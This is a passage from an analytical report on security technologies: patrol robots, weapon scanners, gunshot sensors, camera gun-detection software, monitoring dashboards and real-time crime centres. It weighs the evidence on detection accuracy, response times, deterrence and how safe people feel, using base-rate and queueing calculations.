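Neither Knightscope nor the critics quoted here cite a controlled trial of a patrol robot's effect on crime, and none of the deployments above reported results from a comparison site. A single park has too few crime reports to reveal a modest effect. If Salt Lake Park averaged 37 reports every seven months and a robot reduced them by 15%, it would prevent about six, but the difference between two such periods typically varies by about nine through chance alone.

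A trial could get around this by pooling many sites. If the group with robots and the group without them average $n$ incidents each, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall at the usual 5% significance level, the logarithm of 0.85 has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{(\ln 0.85)^2} \approx 594.$$

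That is about 12 sites in each group if each site averages 50 incidents during the trial, which would take nine or ten months at a park like Salt Lake Park.

This assumes that all sites have the same underlying crime rate. If their rates typically differ from the average by 25%, in ways that past records don't predict, the trial would need about 50 sites in each group. Researchers could reduce that number by pairing sites with similar histories and randomly choosing which site in each pair gets a robot.

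Knightscope has had opportunities to run a study like this. It told investors that at the end of 2020 it had a backlog of 27 robots to deliver. If it had drawn lots to decide which clients got theirs first, those still waiting could have served as the comparison group, provided the wait was long enough and the clients shared their crime records.

A trial of whether security robots deter crime would have to count crimes that victims report, because counting the robots' own detections would make the sites with robots look worse. It would also have to count crimes nearby, to check for displacement, and keep guards, lighting and gates the same at sites with and without robots. Adding a third group of sites with an equally conspicuous fixed camera would show whether the robot's movement helps.

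## Camera and sensor analytics: from detection to false alarm

Detection software avoids some of the problems that ended the robot pilots, because it runs on fixed sensors that don't have to climb stairs or find their way. It still has to tell a gun from a laptop, or a gunshot from a firework, and guns are so rare in most places that even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms.

### How a signal becomes an alert

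In most of these systems, a sensor records something, software scores how closely it resembles a weapon or a gunshot, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons and gunshots but also causes more false alarms.

The Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner used in more than 800 American schools, as well as in stadiums and hospitals. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. (This Ferguson is a US trade regulator, not the law professor who criticised patrol robots.) The digital-rights group EFF quotes a government complaint alleging that the scanner detects only metal, so harmless metal objects can set it off.

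Gun-detection software uses a neural network, trained on many labelled pictures, to search each image from a video camera for anything that looks like a gun. It can't detect a gun in a bag or under a coat, so it can raise the alarm only once someone has the weapon out.

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through microphones spread around a neighbourhood. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) explains that the system locates a bang from the angles and times at which the sound reaches different sensors. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang a tenth of a second before another, the source is about 34 metres closer to the first. Comparing several microphones this way gives a location. A ShotSpotter employee then listens to the recording, ideally for less than a minute, and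 alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire.

### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real weapons that trigger an alert. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or objects that trigger one. A guard who has just received an alert needs to know something else, which is how often alerts are right. That depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false alarm rate and $b$ the base rate, then

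$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose 10,000 people enter a building and 2 of them are armed. A scanner detects 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 4% of unarmed people. On average it gives 1.8 correct alerts and about 400 false ones ($9{,}998 \times 0.04$), so only about 1 alert in 223 is correct.

Better sensitivity would hardly change this. A scanner that caught every weapon would still raise about 200 false alarms for each weapon it found. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4% would help much more, but about 96% of alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be right, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 2 of every 10,000 harmless people.

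The scanner in this example is still useful. Someone it flags is about 22 times as likely to be armed as the average visitor, and guards can find 90% of the weapons by searching about 400 people instead of 10,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 400 people. A quick look in a bag delays each of them by a minute, but if the police arrived with their guns drawn, the same false alarm rate would be intolerable.

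A seller may claim that a product detects weapons, speeds up the response, or deters people, and each claim needs its own evidence. To measure sensitivity, testers have to present the system with weapons they know are there. To show a faster response, they have to compare arrival times with and without the system. For deterrence, they need trials like those that have tested guards and cameras.

### Weapon scanners at the door

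In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv, alleging that it had falsely advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, one of the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student.

School officials responded by raising the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that means half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning. Searching half the students at random would find half of the weapons, so the scanner must catch far more than half at that setting to be worth having.

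Evolv introduced another setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC complained that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

Evolv had also promoted a test by a sports-security research centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". As Ferguson summarises the complaint, Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. This leaves little reason to rely on the test as evidence of detection.

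Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about accuracy, speed or labour costs without reliable evidence from objective tests by qualified people. Some schools also got the right to cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they knew what they were getting. A month's trial is long enough to show a school how often the scanner flags laptops, but too short to show how often it misses guns.

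In the summer of 2024, New York police scanned people with Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations in a 30-day trial. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%, close to the rate in the example above. CBS News reported that the scans found 12 knives and no guns.

We can learn almost nothing about the scanner's sensitivity from its failure to find any guns, though critics took that as a failure of the scanner. If 2 in every 10,000 riders carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. Police could have learned more in an afternoon by walking through with test guns. Thirty passes without a miss would be good evidence that the scanner misses fewer than about one in ten guns carried that way.

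If each knife was found through a correct alert, 12 of 130 alerts were right, or about 9%. An alert from the same scanner can be fairly informative about knives but almost worthless as a sign of a gun, simply because the base rate of carrying a knife is higher.

Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect guns. At the trial's false alarm rate, such turnstiles would wrongly flag about 43,000 of every million people passing through.

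The trial also left the claim about speed untested. The police statement on the results was four sentences long and left out how long each scan took, how many officers the machines needed and how many riders refused. A door scanner has one advantage over a patrol robot, which is that a guard stands beside it. The rest of the response chain therefore takes seconds, unless the guard is busy checking someone's laptop.

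These scanners are visible, so they might deter people from bringing weapons. The Granite School District in Utah calls its scanners an "effective deterrent" and told KSL that their introduction correlated strongly with a drop in weapons on campus. That is weak evidence without similar schools for comparison. The district may be counting the weapons its staff find, and that number would also fall if students learned which knives the scanners miss or used another door. Injuries, or weapons found away from the entrance, would be better measures.

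There is clearer evidence that scanners don't deter everyone. NBC Chicago lists stabbings at schools in Columbus, Ohio, in 2023 and Buffalo, New York, after Evolv scanners arrived. But these cases can't show how many other students left their knives at home. The Legal Aid Society, which provides free lawyers to New Yorkers, called the subway scanners "security theater" (Lilley, 2024, *AI-powered weapon scanners fail pilot program in New York City subways*). The subway trial gives no sign that riders were safer, but it was too small and too poorly measured to show that they weren't.

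### Microphones that listen for gunfire

ShotSpotter has a much longer record than Evolv, and the main dispute about it is what counts as a false alarm. The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that police answered from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

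The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of gunshot alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, found that 47 had other causes, such as firecrackers, and couldn't tell what had caused the other 771.

In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking objects that an alert with no evidence at the scene isn't necessarily false, because a shooter may pick up the shell casings and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. It also argues that the recording is itself evidence of gunfire. The company says an analytics firm put the false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years.

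The company is right that missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm, but its 0.5% figure is hard to believe for New York. Police there classed 5% of the June alerts as unfounded, ten times the company's rate, before counting any of the 771 they couldn't resolve. The share of alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of those 771 was gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were. The audits can't narrow this range much. It would help to know how often police find evidence after a 911 call about gunfire, because a similarly low rate would suggest that shootings often leave little to find.

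New York's contract didn't settle the matter either, because its performance score ignored false alarms. The score was

$$\frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{shootings missed} + \text{shootings wrongly dismissed}},$$

and the target was 90%. This looks like sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a real shooting. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, failed to pick up 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 more, for a score of 78%. Had it sent another 165 alerts about fireworks, the score would have risen to 90% ($270/300$).

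Nobody has shown that the company did this, but the New York City Comptroller later said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave it a strong incentive to over-report. If only a fifth of the February alerts were real, the system detected 21 of 51 shootings, or 41%. Its true sensitivity that month could therefore have been from about 40% to 78%, or lower if some shootings went unreported.

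There is better evidence that ShotSpotter speeds up police response. In June 2023, officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is far smaller than the five minutes in publicly available claims. It is also only a rough estimate of the sensors' effect, because the alerts and calls didn't all concern the same incidents or neighbourhoods.

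Neither average includes the time between the gunshot and the alert or 911 call. ShotSpotter took 43 seconds to send an alert, so police arrived about 4 minutes 33 seconds after the shot. The system would save 55 seconds if a witness called 911 immediately, and almost three minutes if the witness waited two minutes. The New York police argue that people often hesitate before calling, which is plausible, but nobody measured how long they wait.

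Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no matching 911 call, so the police might never have known about them without the sensors. SoundThinking, the vendor, says its system alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did. If that is right, the system may have saved some of those people's lives, though an independent analysis of survival would be more convincing.

A much-quoted Brookings Institution study suggests that only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call. The study used ShotSpotter's own data to count shootings, so the true share is higher if many of those alerts were false. In New York, callers reported 73% of confirmed shootings, but that figure is probably too high for gunfire in general because a 911 call was one of the ways police could confirm a shooting.

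The evidence that gunshot sensors deter crime is poor. The sensors are hidden, and even the New York police don't know exactly where, so they can't deter by presence. They might still work as LoJack's hidden car trackers did, by making it riskier to fire a gun anywhere in a neighbourhood. Alerts also bring police cars to the street, and patrols can deter crime.

Mares and Blackburn tested this in St. Louis in a 2020 study that the Chicago inspector general cites. After the sensors were installed, police responded to 80% more reports of gunfire, but the study found no significant reduction in crime attributable to them. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties also found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests. A county is usually much larger than the area its sensors cover, so the second study could have missed a local effect. The St. Louis result is more telling because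 crime didn't clearly fall even though police responded far more often. Perhaps police deter less crime by arriving minutes after a shooting than by patrolling unpredictably beforehand.

False alarms have also affected people who had nothing to do with any shooting. The inspector general found that some Chicago officers explained stops by citing how often alerts came from the area, rather than a particular alert. If fireworks set off many of those alerts, the officers were counting false alarms as grounds for suspicion.

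These audits cover 2020 to 2023, and the software may have improved since. Newer evidence has not settled the argument. The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026) reports complaints about a University of Chicago study that did not look at gunshots. *Phoenix renews \$6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that there was still limited data showing the technology works when Phoenix renewed a \$6 million contract for it in December 2026. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. More than two years later, it was still revising a plan to test such technology, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

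### Software that looks for guns in video

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a student named Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School and handcuffed him. Omnilert, the software that analyzes the school system's camera feeds, had flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Allen told The Banner that he had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice and that the officers found only the empty bag on him.

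Safety staff cancelled the software's false alert within two minutes, but the principal didn't know that and mistakenly reported it to a police officer, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

The company and Maryland's inspector general for education disagree on why the software raised the alert. The company said the bag looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the cause was the position and angle of Allen's hand, The Banner reports. If investigators can't tell what a network reacted to in a single image, they will struggle to predict which other images will trigger false alerts.

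The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and movement, not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather was not persuaded. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete, because software that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, for instance if few of them appeared in its training pictures. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students.

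The incident's consequences were unusual, but the false alarm was routine. The school system had received thousands of alerts since it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them needed a call to the police. A share this low is what one would expect from the base-rate calculation, although it only approximates the share of alerts that were correct. A police officer's holstered gun would be a correct detection that needs no call, and a convincing toy might justify one.

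Video makes the base-rate problem worse because the software checks so many images, any of which can trigger a false alarm. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the county's schools. If the software checked one image a second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would check 342 million images daily. Even if only one in 100 million images triggered a false alarm, there would be three or four false alarms a day, or about 600 in a school year.

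No one knows what share of guns the software would catch. Its thousands of alerts show how often it mistakes harmless objects for guns, but not how often it misses a gun, and too few real guns appear in schools to measure that rate. The school system could find out by having police carry unloaded guns past its cameras at different distances and in different light.

The evidence on speed is just as weak. County councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases where Omnilert provided information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement with the schools and police gave no details. An alert could plausibly save time if a gunman crossed a parking lot with a rifle in his hands, but it would save very little if he drew a pistol in a crowded corridor, where people would call for help within seconds. The Baltimore County figures also provide no evidence of deterrence.

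Newer vision-language models, which can answer plain-language questions about a picture, might reduce false alarms by rechecking each flagged image. Suppose such a model dismissed 95% of false alarms and kept 95% of correct alerts. In the example of 10,000 visitors, the 400 false alarms would fall to 20, and about 8% of alerts would be correct instead of 0.4%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both systems would analyze the same blurred image and could make the same mistake.

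The order of the checks would also matter. Human reviewers at Kenwood High School had already judged the image correctly, so a model that only helped them decide would not have spared Allen. Filtering out the image before anyone received an alert would have spared him, but a model that did this would sometimes filter out a real gun too, with nobody to overrule it.

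## Monitoring dashboards and who answers the alert

An alert from a camera, gunshot sensor or robot usually appears on a dashboard, where an operator has to notice it, check it and send someone. This process failed at Kenwood High School because the principal didn't know that staff had cancelled a false alert. It can also fail if nobody checks an alert in time or gets to the scene before the offender leaves.

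### How alerts pile up

Suppose a control room gets 60 alerts an hour and each takes 90 seconds to check. That is 90 minutes of work every hour, enough for one and a half operators. A single operator working without a break can check only 40 of the alerts and misses the other 20.

Halving the number of alerts helps less than one might expect, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait before anyone looks at one is

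$$\frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $s$ is the time each check takes and $\rho$ is the share of the time the operator is busy. At 30 alerts an hour the operator is busy 75% of the time, and the average alert waits 135 seconds. At 36 an hour the operator is busy 90% of the time, which may look efficient to a manager, but the average wait is almost seven minutes.

Even at 30 alerts an hour, a three-minute theft would usually be over before the operator finished checking the alert. AI could remove that delay, but a guard six minutes away would still arrive three minutes after the theft ended.

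Responding to alerts faster takes many more guards. Halving the distance each guard travels means each covers a quarter of the area, so cutting the journey from six minutes to three takes about four times as many guards. If checking the alert uses up 90 seconds of those three minutes, only 90 seconds remain for travel, which takes about 16 times as many guards as the six-minute journey.

### What operators miss

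People also overlook things that are plainly visible on their screens. *Looking for trouble* describes an experiment by Tickner and Poulton in which people watched prison camera video for suspicious events. They detected 83% of the events with four monitors and 84% with nine, but only 64% with sixteen. In separate interviews, half of camera operators said they felt comfortable watching up to four screens at once.

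Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time operators and 31 novices to look for four kinds of behaviour in a 90-minute video. The participants detected only half of the examples and raised many false alarms. Novices and operators who did general surveillance work got worse as time passed, while specialist operators held steady for the first hour and then improved.

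*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that attention in laboratory tasks typically starts to decline within 15 minutes. Whether this happens in real control rooms is less clear. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of declining vigilance but only four from real workplaces, one of which found no decline among 16 radar operators.

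Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested whether viewers who were busy with one incident would notice another. They showed 171 people a video of an alley and asked them to describe anything suspicious. While a group argued and one of them stole a bicycle, a woman behind them either left a parcel on the ground or walked through dressed as a pirate. Viewers missed the parcel 55% of the time and the pirate 79% of the time. About half of the viewers were soldiers who regularly monitored cameras, and they did no better than the rest.

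In a pilot test, all 20 viewers who knew what to look for saw it. This is a good argument for detection software, since an alert tells the operator where to look. But Näsholm and colleagues also cite a simulated luggage-screening task in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If operators treat alerts the same way, they will dismiss more of the real threats when nearly all alerts are false. If the software detected 90% of guns and the operator dismissed 30% of the correct alerts, together they would catch only 63% of guns.

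### What dedicated patrol cars added in Newark

Newark's police had two operators on each shift to watch 146 cameras. Operators' reports went into the same dispatch queue as 911 calls, and they often didn't bother to file one. One operator said of an incident she hadn't reported that "by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone". The system produced about 27 detections a week when it was new and smaller, but about two a week after it grew to 146 cameras.

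In *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) tested whether a faster response would make the cameras more effective. They sorted 38 areas with cameras into 19 similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair. An extra operator watched only the chosen areas and could radio two patrol cars that had no other calls to answer. The scheme ran from 8 p.m. to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks in 2011.

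The operator reported 74 incidents. Officers acted on 64 of them and made 39 arrests. In the same weeks a year earlier, operators had reported four incidents in those areas. The table shows calls to the police during patrol hours, with the effect Piza and colleagues estimated after adjusting for earlier crime and the size of each area.

| Type of call | Areas with the scheme, 2010 to 2011 | Other areas, 2010 to 2011 | Estimated effect |
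|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 40 to 25 | 21 to 34 | −48% |
| Social disorder | 40 to 45 | 22 to 48 | −49% |
| Drug activity | 17 to 41 | 21 to 44 | −6% (not significant) |

The first two effects are large but uncertain. The 95% interval for violence runs from a fall of about 73% to a fall of about 1%. The areas with the scheme happened to start with almost twice as much violence as the others, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The 2011 counts alone, 25 against 34, differ by only 26%, which could easily be chance. Over all hours of the 11 weeks, the 41% fall in disorder was statistically significant, but the 22% fall in violence was not.

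If the effect was real, the presence of cameras can't explain it, because both groups of areas had them. Visible patrols probably can't either, because the cars were unmarked and, between incidents, patrolled a zone that included both groups. The remaining explanations are the extra operator and the quicker response, which the trial didn't test separately.

The cars seem to have mattered a great deal, because operators had previously not reported offences they saw when they expected no one to come in time. Police acted on 86% of operators' reports during the trial, compared with about half across the whole camera system in the previous year. Piza and colleagues also cite interviews in which prisoners worried more about the police response than about the cameras. Prisoners whom cameras had helped to catch or convict took the cameras more seriously.

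A camera operator can therefore add to deterrence if offenders learn from arrests that someone will come. The effect may not last once the response stops. In the 11 weeks after the trial, neither violence nor disorder was significantly lower in the areas that had used the scheme, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect.

### Real-time crime centres

A real-time crime centre is a police control room that combines cameras, licence-plate readers, gunshot sensors and police records, with analysts who pass information to officers. The United States had at least 143 of them by 2023, according to Arietti (2023), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*

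Chicago began opening real-time crime centres in individual police districts in 2017, after homicides rose 60% in 2016. The first evaluation, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (2019), linked the centres to falls in crime of 3% to 17%. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, objected that the evaluation's statistical method can be substantially biased when districts open centres at different times. They used several other methods to build comparison groups whose earlier crime trends matched those of the districts with centres.

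Researchers estimated that shootings and violent felonies fell by 32% in the first month and by 21% over the first three months. The effect then seemed to fade. The city had put the first centres where gun violence was highest and rising fastest, so some of the early fall could be regression to the mean, although the comparison groups should remove part of it. The researchers' own centre had also supplied analysts to the police.

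The centres brought no extra officers, but they did change daily planning and management, which Kapustin and colleagues consider the important part. The study therefore can't show whether better information from the screens would have reduced crime without those changes.

HunchLab, one of the programs used in the centres, marked small areas for extra patrols. It chose partly at random which high-crime areas to show on each shift, which allowed a separate test of whether officers acted on what they saw on the screen. Officers spent noticeably more time in the marked areas in some districts than in others, where they seem to have largely ignored the suggestions. Kapustin and colleagues found no clear sign that extra patrols would have done less good in those districts.

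The centres may be more useful after a crime than during one. Arietti found that Chicago's centres were associated with a 5% rise in the clearance rate for violent crime and a 12% rise for property crime. These are relative increases, so a 12% rise would take a clearance rate of 10% to 11.2%. Arietti's study built on the method of the first evaluation, so the objection to that method may also apply to these findings.

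Police departments' own comparisons are harder to trust. KIRO 7 reports that Seattle's police analysed 220,000 calls and found that officers were three times as likely to arrest a suspect when analysts helped them. But analysts presumably spend more time on calls with a suspect to look for, such as stolen cars, than on noise complaints, and those calls are more likely to end in an arrest even without an analyst's help.

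Baltimore copied Chicago's model in 2018. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (2025) compared four of the city's centres with similar places that had none, and found mixed effects but generally more recorded crime. The study suggests that police were detecting offences that would otherwise have gone unreported. That is plausible, since the increase was concentrated in outdoor crimes and crimes against people, but a failure to prevent crime could produce the same figures.

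Police leaders usually argue for real-time crime centres by describing pursuits. *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), from PERF, an association of police executives, describes how the centre in Scottsdale, Arizona, used plate readers and traffic cameras to track a man wanted for several stabbings to a mall parking lot. These centres are better suited to pursuits, which can last for hours and leave time to check the screens and send officers, than to quick crimes such as stealing a bag from a parked car.

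### One analyst for a whole site

In October 2026, Knightscope (2026) announced an advance in Signals, its dashboard with a live model of the site, and claimed in the headline that one analyst can now "See, Patrol, and Protect an Entire Site from Anywhere". To support this claim, it advertised a live public demonstration by its chief executive on 5 November.

A demonstration can show that one person can call up any camera or send a robot to a door, but not how many alerts that person would miss on an ordinary night. One analyst should cope with 10 alerts an hour, since checking them takes only 15 minutes. But a real break-in might keep the analyst on the phone to the police for 20 minutes, during which three more alerts would arrive on average, or 20 more at a rate of 60 an hour. Keeping one analyst at the screen around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, since a week has 168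 hours.

"Protect" is the hardest part of the claim to support, because protection depends on who goes to the scene. Knightscope's executives told investors in November that their strategy combines autonomous technology with traditional guarding (Bosch, 2026, *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*). The Newark trial suggests this combination is sensible, provided the guards are close enough and have no other calls to answer.

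### What dashboards count

Dashboards can easily count alerts, patrol hours and detections, but offences that somebody interrupted or prevented are much harder to count. Police1 (2025) reports that a centre in Irvine, California, had helped with more than 4,490 calls in about a year, and that property crime had fallen 11%. The number of calls shows that analysts were busy, but the fall in crime doesn't show that their work reduced it, because there is no comparison city. Fewer than half of the 44 police agencies in a survey that Arietti cites had documented their centres' impact.

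A centre in Tallahassee, Florida, has published unusually full figures. Its analysts reviewed 68,422 licence-plate alerts in 2025, 90% more than a smaller predecessor reviewed in 2022, according to *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida* (Stults, Brancale and colleagues, 2026). The centre also recorded 119 stolen-vehicle recoveries, one for every 575 plate alerts.

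The increase in activity coincided with some better results. Vehicle theft had been rising before the centre opened in 2023, and then began to fall. The share of stolen vehicles that police recovered stopped falling. Crimes against people didn't change. The study compared the area only with its own past, so a wider fall in car theft could have produced the same pattern, though plate readers would plausibly help most with stolen cars. The centre probably deterred few thieves by reputation, because fewer than a quarter of the residents who answered a survey had heard of it.

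Activity can also rise while protection gets worse. Suppose the control room with 60 alerts an hour adds sensors that produce another 60, all false. Its one operator still checks 40 an hour. The monthly report will show twice as many detections, but the chance that the operator checks a given real alert will have fallen from two thirds to one third. Patrol hours have a similar flaw, since a robot logs the same hours whether the nearest guard is one minute away or thirty.

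Even arrests and other police action can be misleading measures of how well a scheme reduces crime. In Newark, 55 of the operator's 74 reports concerned drugs, the only type of crime in the trial that didn't fall significantly during the scheme. A manager who judged the scheme by its reports would have thought it was doing most to reduce drug dealing.

A manager could learn more about the response by staging break-ins at unannounced times and recording whether a guard arrives within three minutes. If no guard arrives in time in any of ten tests, the true success rate is probably below about 26%, regardless of how many alerts the dashboard shows.

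## Whether visible security makes people feel safer

Customers may feel calmer around a robot with no staff to back it up than around a guard who reaches every staged break-in within three minutes. Reassurance has value even if crime stays the same, because fear makes people worry, stay at home or take longer routes. It is also easier to measure than deterrence. Researchers can ask people how safe they feel before and after a security measure arrives, and ask the same questions in a similar place without it.

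### Cameras

For *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, a British Home Office study, Gill and Spriggs (2005) surveyed more than 4,000 people on nine housing estates and in three town or city centres before CCTV was installed, and a similar number afterwards. Worry about crime fell wherever they measured it, but it usually fell in the comparison areas too. It fell further with cameras in only four places, and the difference was statistically significant in only two of those. Feelings of safety rose almost everywhere, but never significantly more than in the comparison area.

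Even in the two places with a significant effect, people who knew about the cameras worried more than people who didn't, by 19% and 10%. Gill and Spriggs suggest that the cameras made the area seem like more of a problem than residents had thought. Anxious people may also be more likely to notice cameras. On all nine estates, recent victims of crime worried more than other residents, so cameras that reduced crime would probably reduce fear too, even if seeing them didn't reassure anyone.

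Ditton's *Crime and the City* reports 3,074 street interviews conducted in Glasgow before and after the city centre got 32 cameras in 1994. About a quarter of people in the centre felt unsafe, and that share did not fall after the cameras were installed. The share who said they sometimes avoided the centre rose from 50% to 65% over two years, while avoidance fell from 43% to 37% in two comparison areas. Fifteen months after installation, only 41% of people in the centre knew about the cameras, and they felt no safer than the rest.

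Ditton points out a flaw in this method. If cameras persuade timid people to come back to a place, average fear among visitors can rise even though nobody has become more afraid. But he found no sign that people had become more willing to use the centre.

People expect more comfort from cameras than they get. In Glasgow, 56% said cameras would make them feel safer in the street where they were standing. In the Home Office study, 15% of people surveyed beforehand thought cameras would lead them to visit places they avoided, but only 2% to 7% of estate residents later said they had done so. People who trust cameras don't necessarily feel safe. *Exploring Public's Perception of Safety and Video Surveillance Technology* (2023), a survey of 410 people in Charlotte, North Carolina, found that younger women tended to feel less secure yet trusted the existing cameras.

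A systematic review of 47 studies, *Environmental interventions to reduce fear of crime*, found little evidence that either cameras or better street lighting reduces fear. National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, reports that the reviewers rated 34 of the studies as low quality and that 22 included no tests of statistical significance. A modest benefit therefore remains possible. Home security improvements looked more promising, and a companion review of British interviews, *Fear of crime and the environment*, suggests a reason. Some people found locks and secure entry systems reassuring, but shutters and security gates in public places often made them more afraid. Unlike a lock on their own door, a row of shutters doesn't protect passers-by and is mainly a sign that the shopkeepers expect trouble.

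### Police, guards and school scanners

Police officers can have the same effect as the shutters. Jarrett (2013), in *It's not just criminals who feel unsafe when the police are around*, describes two studies by Evelien van de Veer and her colleagues. In the first, they asked more than 200 shoppers in Amsterdam how safe they felt, some with a police patrol in view and some without. The patrol made no difference overall. Men felt less safe when police were nearby, but a difference that appears only in a subgroup could easily be chance. In the second, they showed 124 students a picture of a street, with or without an officer edited in. The officer made a graffiti-covered alley seem safer and a leafy residential street seem less safe.

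Van de Veer's team thought an officer might draw people's attention to possible danger. In the alley, people have already noticed the danger, so the officer only adds protection. The Psychologist reports that cameras also increased fear in certain contexts in one experiment, and that large numbers of Neighbourhood Watch signs increased fear in a North American study.

Most research on schools points in this direction too, but none of it is strong. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a review by an American expert committee, singles out two studies as the most useful. In both, students at schools with metal detectors felt less safe than students at schools without them. One covered 13,386 students in 130 schools. But both used the same national survey of adolescents, so the second does little to confirm the first. Dangerous schools are also more likely to buy metal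 detectors, and a study can adjust for that only as far as its data allow.

Other studies, however, have linked security measures to feeling safer. The committee cites one that linked metal detectors to less fear, though not to less violence, and interviews in Flint, Michigan, where many students said security measures made them feel safer. Flint has a lot of crime, so its students may resemble people looking at the alley rather than the leafy street. Connell, in *Fear of Crime at School*, found that students who knew of more security measures were more likely to feel safe.

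Where cameras are placed may also matter. Safety+Health's *Students feel less safe in schools with indoor security cameras* reports a study of Maryland schools in which students felt less safe where there were more indoor cameras and safer where there were security officers. A moderate number of outdoor cameras was associated with a stronger sense of support. The researchers suggested that students see outdoor cameras as protection and indoor cameras as a sign that they are under suspicion.

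The National Academies committee found no study that compared types of metal detector or how often schools used them. So we don't know whether a scanner that wrongly stops half the students every morning frightens them more than one that wrongly stops a few.

### Robots in the street

For *Robots in the City* (November 2026), the newest study of robots and street safety, Jang, Lee and colleagues made 18 images of three streets in Seoul, by day and at midnight, with no robot, a small delivery robot or a humanoid. They gave two AI models, Qwen and Gemma, 500 invented personas, each with an age, a job and an income, and asked which of two images looked safer. Twenty-five real people did the same task. The table shows how often each group judged a street with a robot safer than the same street without one.

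| Who judged | Delivery robot, day | Delivery robot, night | Humanoid, day | Humanoid, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people | 51% | 68% | 19% | 37% |
| Qwen with 500 personas | 32% | 58% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma with 500 personas | 31% | 51% | 5% | 53% |

Everyone liked robots better at night, which fits the Amsterdam pictures. One man said a robot gave him something to rely on at night, when the street felt dangerous, but seemed like a threat by day, when the street felt safer. The type of road mattered less, and the two models disagreed about it, with Gemma favouring the delivery robot most on small local roads and Qwen favouring it least there.

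People and models were both told that the humanoid patrolled the street for security and helped pedestrians, yet even at night people preferred the empty street in 63% of comparisons. This result should worry anyone selling security robots, although the humanoid's job may not be the reason for it. The humanoid differed from the delivery robot in shape as well as function, and nobody was shown a wheeled security robot such as the K5.

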